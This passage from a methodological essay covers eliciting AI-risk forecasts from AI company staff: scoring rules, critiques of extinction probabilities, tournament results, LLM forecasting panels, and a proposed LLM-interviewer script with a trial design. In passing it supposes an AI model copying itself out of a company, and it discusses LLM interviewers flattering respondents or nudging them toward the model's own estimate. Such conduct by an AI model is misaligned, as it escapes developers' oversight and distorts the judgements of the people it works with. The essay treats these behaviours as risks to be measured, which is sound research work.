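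Clear wording matters as much here as in the risk questions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scored ten of her own January predictions about AI. She thought her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had plainly failed, but when she checked, the result was more ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to a similar problem with a question about when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

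Leakage occurs when a respondent can look up the answer or has already seen it. An engineer who says 99% after reading the benchmark result that morning has shown access to the result rather than good judgement. The interviewer should ask, "Have you seen this result or heard about it from someone who has?" and exclude the forecast from the score if the respondent says yes. Forecasts can also leak information. If eight of ten engineers suddenly give 95% to a release by Friday, anyone who sees the file learns something valuable, so the researcher should lock the forecasts away until the outcome is public.

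Inside knowledge that helps staff forecast without giving them the answer is one of the reasons to interview them. To measure how much it helps, the researcher can put the same questions to skilled outsiders. Suppose staff average a Brier score of 0.12 on questions about their own company and the outsiders average 0.18, while both groups average 0.18 on questions about other companies. Then the staff's advantage probably comes from what they know rather than from better reasoning, and the researcher could infer little from it about their skill at forecasting extinction.

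Some staff can also bring about the outcome they forecast. A team leader who gives a release by June a 90% chance can make the forecast come true by cutting a test. The interviewer should ask whether the respondent or their team could change the result and, if the answer is yes, score the respondent on other questions instead. For the same reason, paying staff for accuracy on anything they control is unwise.

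Internal metrics are the most useful subject but also the most awkward, because an outside researcher can't check the answers and staff need permission to share them. The company could appoint someone to report only "yes" or "no" for each question after its date has passed, without seeing who forecast what. If the company won't agree, the researcher should drop these questions, because staff may be too generous when they score their own forecasts.

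### Estimates that nobody can score

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that extinction estimates lack adequate evidence. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past cases, as car insurers do, or deduce it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate that of large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and nobody has a comparably reliable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a government needs a better justification than this to restrict what people may do.

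Shendruk (2026) applied this argument to Hubinger's "above 10%" a week after he posted it, and called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Her article also gives his deadline as 2030, though he had written "within the next decade", which shows how soon an estimate can be repeated with the wrong time frame.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record would show that these estimates are reliable. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

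This claim is too strong. Their calculation compares overall scores, and the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events. Among the second forecaster's 1% answers alone, about half as many events happened as should have, and roughly 3,000 such answers would be enough to show this. That is still far more than any engineer will give in an interview. Their other reason for distrusting track records is harder to answer. Being good at forecasting elections doesn't show that a person can forecast alien landings, and forecasting extinction by AI may be just as different from forecasting a benchmark result.

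They also suspect that forecasters exaggerate, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes answers near zero when the event happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score encourages people to report the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely should report 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle figure but is the right probability to use for a bet.

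Their conclusion also has a gap, which a reader pointed out under the essay. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if the evidence can't support a probability of extinction, it's hard to see how it supports that claim. Lohn (2026) takes a milder position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but allows that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, and recommends ways to handle uncertainty that don't depend on a single probability.

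Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also doesn't extend to forecasts of AI milestones, or to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. Interviews can provide those explanations, which are missing from a survey that publishes only an average. Researchers can also test an extinction estimate in three ways without waiting for the outcome, though none of them is sufficient.

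Interviewers already check for coherence when they notice that an engineer's answers can't all be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results pass one such check. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 10% for one related to AI, and the second figure should not exceed the first. But passing these checks doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because a person who puts extinction at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50% can both pass every check.

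People can score estimates of intermediate events sooner. For example, the same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI disaster will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought that such a disaster, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035, which people can check in those years.

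Intermediate events that bear on extinction are hard to find. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. It had them search together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. An interviewer can do something similar with one engineer. Suppose the engineer says the risk is 15% if a model copies itself out of a company by 2030 and 4% if none does. In 2030, the interviewer can check whether the engineer's estimate has changed accordingly.

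Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. On questions such as the effects of Covid policies, it has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It relies on the idea that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and so closer to the forecasts of others who work hard. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction, and point out that everyone can now copy the published medians. For AI company staff, it's more useful for measuring whether they know what their colleagues think. Asking "What do you think the median answer on your team will be?" takes ten seconds, and would reveal a team in which everyone wrongly believes they are the only one worried.

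### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to get people to resolve disagreements about extinction was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. They answered 172 questions and earned money for persuasive arguments and for predicting other people's forecasts. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

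Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to change either side's view. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated how worried others were.

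The debate's format may have contributed to the stability of the estimates. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants said that the debate took place in written threads, among mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies could take more than a week. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Conversations might have changed people's estimates more, but an interviewer who spends an hour with an engineer still shouldn't expect to bring them closer to the truth about extinction by arguing. The stability is useful for a study of beliefs, because an estimate that survives four months of debate at least doesn't just reflect a passing mood.

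Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
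|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The experts did better, but these four results amount to little more than one, because the same rapid progress in language models produced them all. Over all 38 questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

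The institute found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. So neither people who are worried about the risk nor people who aren't can use this result to say that the better forecasters agree with them. The result is less convincing as evidence that no relation exists, because the participants were so similar in accuracy that 38 questions, many of them related, could hardly distinguish skill from luck.

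Skill on short questions probably carries over to some steps of a long argument and not to others. A person who gave AI a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and then saw it happen, has a reason to expect an AI that could cause a catastrophe sooner than they did before. But that miss isn't evidence about whether such an AI would pursue goals of its own, or whether safeguards would stop it. A bad record is more informative than a good one. If events that an engineer gives a 1% chance happen 10% of the time, nobody should take their 1% for extinction literally, but a colleague with a perfect record on benchmark questions may still be wrong about extinction by a factor of 100.

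### What models can forecast without staff

Language models can now make many of these forecasts by themselves. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the human panel with five copies of one model, each told to act as a different kind of expert.

In a test with known answers, the panels used other AI systems' results on a cybersecurity benchmark to estimate how well a given system would do. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both well behind today's best models, were off by 4.5–6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12–20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' results. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.91–0.98 with the true results and an expected calibration error of only 1.6–4.1 points. Their ranges were much worse, containing the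 true value 39–80% of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two studies of AI-assisted cybercrime. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Their written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question was meant to cover only those victims. Rewording the question removed most of the gap. So a researcher can first test questions on a model panel, before using any staff time.

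Five copies of the same model are not equivalent to five independent experts, though. After seeing the summary, characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. The panels also diverged from human experts on questions about the distant future. For the rise in sea level from melting ice by 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about half the human experts' median. On longer horizons, the two models sometimes disagreed with each other as much as they did with the human experts.

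On public questions about the next few months, models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test, ForecastBench. However, *The copier line* finds that none of the 527 entrants on ForecastBench, human or machine, demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown.

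These tests tend to use questions that anyone can research. Metaculus gives two typical examples, how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A researcher who only wants good probabilities for such events should ask the models, which is cheaper than interviewing engineers.

Interviews with staff can add unpublished evidence, such as how often a safeguard failed last month, and plans, such as whether a team would delay a release after a bad test result. They also show what staff believe, which no forecasting model can supply. To test whether this evidence and these plans improve forecasts, the researcher can have a model running on their own computers answer the calibration questions twice, once with public information alone and once with the anonymised reasons from the interviews as well. If the second set of forecasts scores no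 better, the reasons contain little that helps to predict these events, though they may still explain what staff believe.

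## A full interview script and a trial to test it

As of early December 2026, it seems that no one has published a study in which an LLM interviewer asked AI company staff, or experts in any other field, for probabilities of harm. Researchers have tried most parts of the method separately.

The closest work in method is *Modular AI agents for transportation surveys and interviews* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Their LLM agent interviewed about 53 transport professionals on how language models might change their field. It asked five open questions in a fixed order, requested up to two clarifications for each, and paraphrased every answer so that the respondent could correct it. Several people said the paraphrases helped them answer more precisely. Yu and colleagues also report that these interviews were slightly shorter than five earlier in-person interviews and produced more condensed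 information, but five interviews are too few for a fair comparison. The agent asked about the next one to three years and the next five to ten, but it never asked for a probability.

Human interviewers have obtained probabilities from people at AI companies. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, a member of a major lab's alignment team gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. One person's estimate can therefore more than triple depending on how the event is defined. For this interview series, AI Impacts contacted researchers it already knew or knew of, all of them concerned about AI risk, and it acknowledges that this probably introduced substantial bias.

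Anthropic may have used an LLM to interview its own staff, though about their jobs rather than AI risk. When Anthropic introduced its Interviewer tool, it mentioned findings from the tool about how AI was transforming software engineering at the company. But Anthropic also wrote that researchers designed and conducted its 53 staff interviews, so it's unclear whether Claude asked any of the questions.

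Other work on expert judgement uses LLMs for tasks other than interviewing. Lorenz and Fritz's panels use them in place of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, treats simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human ones, and suggests that people could supply them with knowledge in ordinary language. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) uses AI to help synthesise the views of a small panel of senior experts, under a human facilitator. None of this work shows how having an LLM ask the questions affects an expert's probability estimate.

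### The script

The script below is an untested proposal. It takes about 55 minutes and covers one long-term risk and six near-term events. Respondents type their probabilities into a form the interviewer can't see, so the interviewer can't question some numbers harder than others unless the respondent reveals them.

1. Consent. "A university team runs this study, and no AI company will see your answers. A form, a person or a language model on our own computers will ask the questions, and we'll tell you which after you give your first numbers. We want your opinions, so please don't tell us anything confidential. You can skip any question or stop at any time. We'll delete the recording within 30 days and the anonymised transcript when the analysis ends. We'll keep your numbers and a brief summary of your reasons under a code that only you know, and publish results only for groups of ten or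 more."
2. Calibration questions. For each of six events: "What is the probability, as a percentage, that this happens by the date shown? Have you seen the result, or heard about it from someone who has? Could you or your team change it?"
3. Definition check. The respondent reads the risk question: "What is the probability, as a percentage, that at some point from 2031 to 2050 more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, in events that would not have killed so many people without AI? Include misuse and accidents as well as AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Allow for any laws and safeguards you expect." The interviewer then asks, "Before you give a number, what would have to happen for the answer to be yes?" If the reply leaves something out, the interviewer rereads that part of the question without adding an example.
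4. First private estimate. "Please type your number. I won't see it."
5. Neutral probes. "What were your main reasons?" "What is the least serious event you counted, and what part did AI play in it?" "What past cases, if any, did you compare this with, and how did they turn out?" The interviewer may add two tailored probes that quote the respondent: "You said the monitoring misses some things. Which things?"
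6. Contrary reason. "What's the best reason to think your number is wrong, and would it make the number higher or lower?" Then: "What's the best reason in the other direction?"
7. Coherence check. The form asks for the probability that by the end of 2030 AI can do mental and physical work at least as well as the best humans, the risk if it can, and the risk if it can't. It then shows everyone the same message: "These three answers imply an overall risk of __%. Your first number was __%. Would you like to change any of the four, or leave them?"
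8. Range. "Suppose you spent a month studying this with access to every company's internal results. Realistically, what are the lowest and highest numbers you might end up with? How likely is it, from 50% to 100%, that you'd end up between them?"
9. Second estimate. "Please type the number you'd bet on now, allowing for everything you're unsure of. It can be the same as before. What, if anything, made you change it? What result in the next year would change it again, and by how much?"
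10. Correction of the summary. The respondent reads a summary of at most 100 words, in their own phrases where possible, and answers, "What is wrong here, and what is missing?" The analyst keeps both the original and the corrected version.

The interviewer then asks for reasons, past cases and a contrary reason for each of the six near-term events, spending about three minutes on each. The respondent types a second number for each event.

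The consent text needs to be this specific because staff may know how companies treat interview data. Anthropic says it will store the contents of interviews conducted with its own tool in December 2025 for up to five years and use the responses to improve its models. For sessions after 23 March 2026, it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the participant's choices, and combine them with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude. Those terms may suit a study of everyday AI use, but an engineer could hardly speak freely about a rival or an employer under them.

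The probes also leave out the polite remarks that LLMs tend to add. Barari and colleagues' chatbot began several probes with "That's interesting", which could encourage respondents to say more of whatever they had just said. A plain "Thank you" after every answer is safer.

Respondents should be free to go back and change earlier estimates. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), which describes a way to record how an expert makes decisions, warns that experts may want to revisit an earlier judgement when a later scenario changes how they understand it. The form should therefore save every version of each estimate, along with the time it was entered.

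### An invented exchange

In this invented exchange, an engineer reads the risk question and restates it as "a disaster with AI involved that kills more than a tenth of the world, some time from 2031 to 2050". The interviewer notices nothing wrong, and the engineer types 5%.

The interviewer asks which event was the least serious one the engineer counted and what part AI played in it. "A big nuclear war," the engineer says. "Every army will be using AI by then." The interviewer asks, "Would that war have killed about as many people without AI, or fewer?" The engineer thinks it would have killed about as many.

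The interviewer now rereads the clause about events that would not have killed so many people without AI, and asks, "Does that raise your number, lower it or leave it as it is?" The engineer says, "Lower. Most of it was that war," and types 2%. The engineer was answering a different question when they gave 5%, and has not become more optimistic since, so the analyst should discard the 5%.

Suppose a second engineer also types 5% and mentions a nuclear war, but is thinking of one that starts when an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. This time the interviewer says, "Wars like that would happen with or without AI, so shall we leave them out?" The second engineer hesitates, agrees and types 2%. That is a mistake, because this war would not have happened without AI, so it belongs in the estimate.

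Both records show a fall from 5% to 2% and give the same explanation, that the respondent left out nuclear war. An analyst can tell them apart only by reading the probes. If several people in the pilot interviews have trouble with the same clause, the researcher should add a borderline case to the definition check, such as a war that would have been just as deadly without AI.

### Giving the script to a language model

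A researcher can limit how much of the interview the LLM improvises. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a platform that gives different tasks to separate agents. One writes follow-up questions from the transcript, the interview guide and a list of suggested probes. Another can reword the main questions, either by adding a transition or by building in what the respondent has already said. For a risk interview, the researcher should allow transitions but turn off rewording for questions that ask for a number, since people's estimates depend on the exact words. Adeseye and colleagues similarly generate the response to the last answer, the transition and the next question as separate outputs. This would let a researcher delete the response, where praise and agreement tend to appear.

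A specialist should also review any questions that the LLM drafts in advance. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* compared questions written by an LLM with questions written by people and found them broadly comparable. But the LLM's question about potential partners was too generic and missed a crucial consideration that a specialist would have included.

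The interviewer should be a model that the researcher can keep using. Su and colleagues had to switch models between their two groups of participants because the developer's service no longer offered the first one, DeepSeek-R1. A model with downloadable weights also avoids this problem.

The researcher can test the LLM interviewer on actors before using it with engineers. Korn and colleagues ran simulated interviews in which their LLM uncovered up to 73.7% of what the client needed from the software. For a risk interview, each actor would get a brief with a probability and some reasons for it. Half the briefs would also include one misreading of the question. The researcher would then count how many misreadings the LLM finds and how often it tries to correct an actor who understood the question.

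### The trial

The trial assigns people at random to four groups, which differ in what happens between the first and second numbers.

| Group | Between the two numbers |
|---|---|
| Plain form | Questions about the respondent's career, with no probes |
| Form with fixed probes | The script's standard probes, in writing |
| LLM interviewer | The standard probes and up to two tailored ones per question |
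| Trained human | The same as the LLM interviewer, through the same chat window |

The most important comparison is between the LLM interviewer and the form with fixed probes. If the LLM beats the plain form but not the form with fixed probes, the probes may explain the whole improvement, and a web page can present those without an LLM. The human interviewer types in the same chat window so that the difference between speech and typing doesn't affect the comparison.

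Everyone in a group gets the standard probes, whatever number they gave. If the interviewers followed up only on surprising answers, the trial would have the same bias as Anthropic's follow-ups to its staff survey. The consent form can describe the random assignment without spoiling it, as Barari and colleagues did when they told people that an AI chatbot might ask them follow-up questions.

The researcher should report five outcomes separately, because a combined score could hide worse forecasts behind longer answers.

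| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Response richness | Two coders count the distinct reasons in each transcript and mark any that the interviewer suggested |
| Comprehension errors | At the end, everyone sorts eight short invented events into those that the risk question covers and those that it doesn't |
| Accuracy | Brier scores of the second numbers on near-term questions, compared with the first |
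| Candour | A week later, everyone answers the risk question on an anonymous form that records only their group |
| Drop-out | The share of people who start but never give a second number |

Candour is the hardest to measure, because nobody can see what a respondent really believes. If the typical estimate in the LLM group is 3% in the interview and 8% on the anonymous form, while the plain-form group gives 6% both times, the LLM probably made people hold back. A small gap would be weak evidence of candour, since some people will repeat the number they remember.

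The analysis must include people who drop out, using their first estimates in place of the missing second ones. Otherwise, an interviewer could appear to improve accuracy only because careless forecasters got bored and left.

Each person's six near-term questions should come from a pool of about 60. If everyone answered the same six, one surprising event could determine the trial's result. For example, if the LLM tends to raise people's estimates, it would look good in any quarter when most of the six events happened.

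### How many people it needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 people per group, or 350 in two groups. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. At that rate, 350 interviews would require about 2,550 invitations, nearly twice the number of people who signed the July letter. Comparing the plain form with each of the other three methods would require about 930 people and 6,800 invitations, because it needs four groups and running three tests calls for a stricter threshold for false alarms.

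These figures assume one scored question per person. Asking each person more questions averages out some of the luck, but not the differences in skill between people. If one person's scores on two questions have a correlation of 0.1, asking everyone six questions would cut the number of people needed by three quarters. In a crossover design, each person answers some questions with one method and some with the other, so differences in skill cancel out.

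But 0.3 standard deviations is an ambitious target. If scores on a single question average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, they would have to improve by 0.075, or more than a third. The Good Judgment Project's training improved accuracy by 6–11%. A 10% improvement would be only 0.08 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 14 times as many people.

| Design | People (invitations) for 0.3 standard deviations | People (invitations) for a 10% improvement |
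|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one question each | 350 (2,550) | 4,906 (35,700) |
| Two groups, six questions each | 88 (640) | 1,228 (8,940) |
| Crossover, three questions with each method | 54 (390) | 736 (5,360) |

Nobody could recruit as many people from AI companies as the last column requires. The first private estimates make the trial feasible, because the researcher can compare how much each person's score changed. Both of a person's estimates are scored against the same outcome, so most of the luck cancels out. If the change on one question has a standard deviation of 0.1, a trial with 198 people in two groups could detect a 10% improvement and would need about 1,440 invitations. A crossover would need 118 people and 860 invitations. The assumed correlation and standard deviations are guesses, so the researcher should recalculate the sample sizes after the first 30 interviews.

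In a crossover, participants who have just been asked for contrary reasons in the interview may keep looking for them when they fill in the form, which would make the two methods seem more alike than they are. Half the participants should therefore start with the interview and half with the form, and the researcher should check whether the order mattered. A crossover also can't measure candour or drop-out well, because everyone experiences both methods.

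Outside experts could provide a first sample. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters who already make forecasts about AI. If half of them took part, the sample would be about 195 people, nearly enough for the two-group trial. But they're used to giving probabilities, so probes may help them less than they would help an engineer who has never made a forecast. Published AI researchers are a larger pool. Katja Grace, Korzekwa and their colleagues received predictions from 2,778 of them in October 2023. If those researchers accepted at the rate Field and colleagues found, about 380 would take part.

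It makes sense to compare all four methods on outsiders first, and then use about 120 AI company staff to test only the better interviewer against the form with fixed probes. The outsiders' results on comprehension would probably apply to staff too, but their results on candour probably wouldn't, because an outsider such as a professor has little reason to fear what an AI company thinks of their estimate.

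### Results that would count against the method

Before collecting any data, the researcher should publish the main comparisons and the smallest improvement that would justify the extra time. Su and colleagues specified five comparisons before they analysed their data, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small advantage for tailored questions. A trial of 20 people could find "no significant difference" even if the true difference were large.

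Several results should count against using an LLM interviewer:

- The LLM draws out more reasons than the form with fixed probes, but second numbers score no better or get worse. Researchers could still use it to collect reasons, but not to improve probabilities.
- The form with fixed probes does as well on comprehension and accuracy. The LLM would then add only cost and risk.
- People interviewed by the LLM move from both sides towards the number that the model itself gives for the risk question, and people in the other groups don't. That would suggest that they are picking up the model's own estimate.
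- Respondents sort more of the invented events wrongly after talking to the LLM than after filling in the form, because it explained the question badly.
- Interview estimates fall further below the later anonymous ones in the LLM group than in the others.
- People whose first numbers were highest drop out of the LLM group most often. Its average would then understate how worried staff are, even if everyone who stayed was honest.
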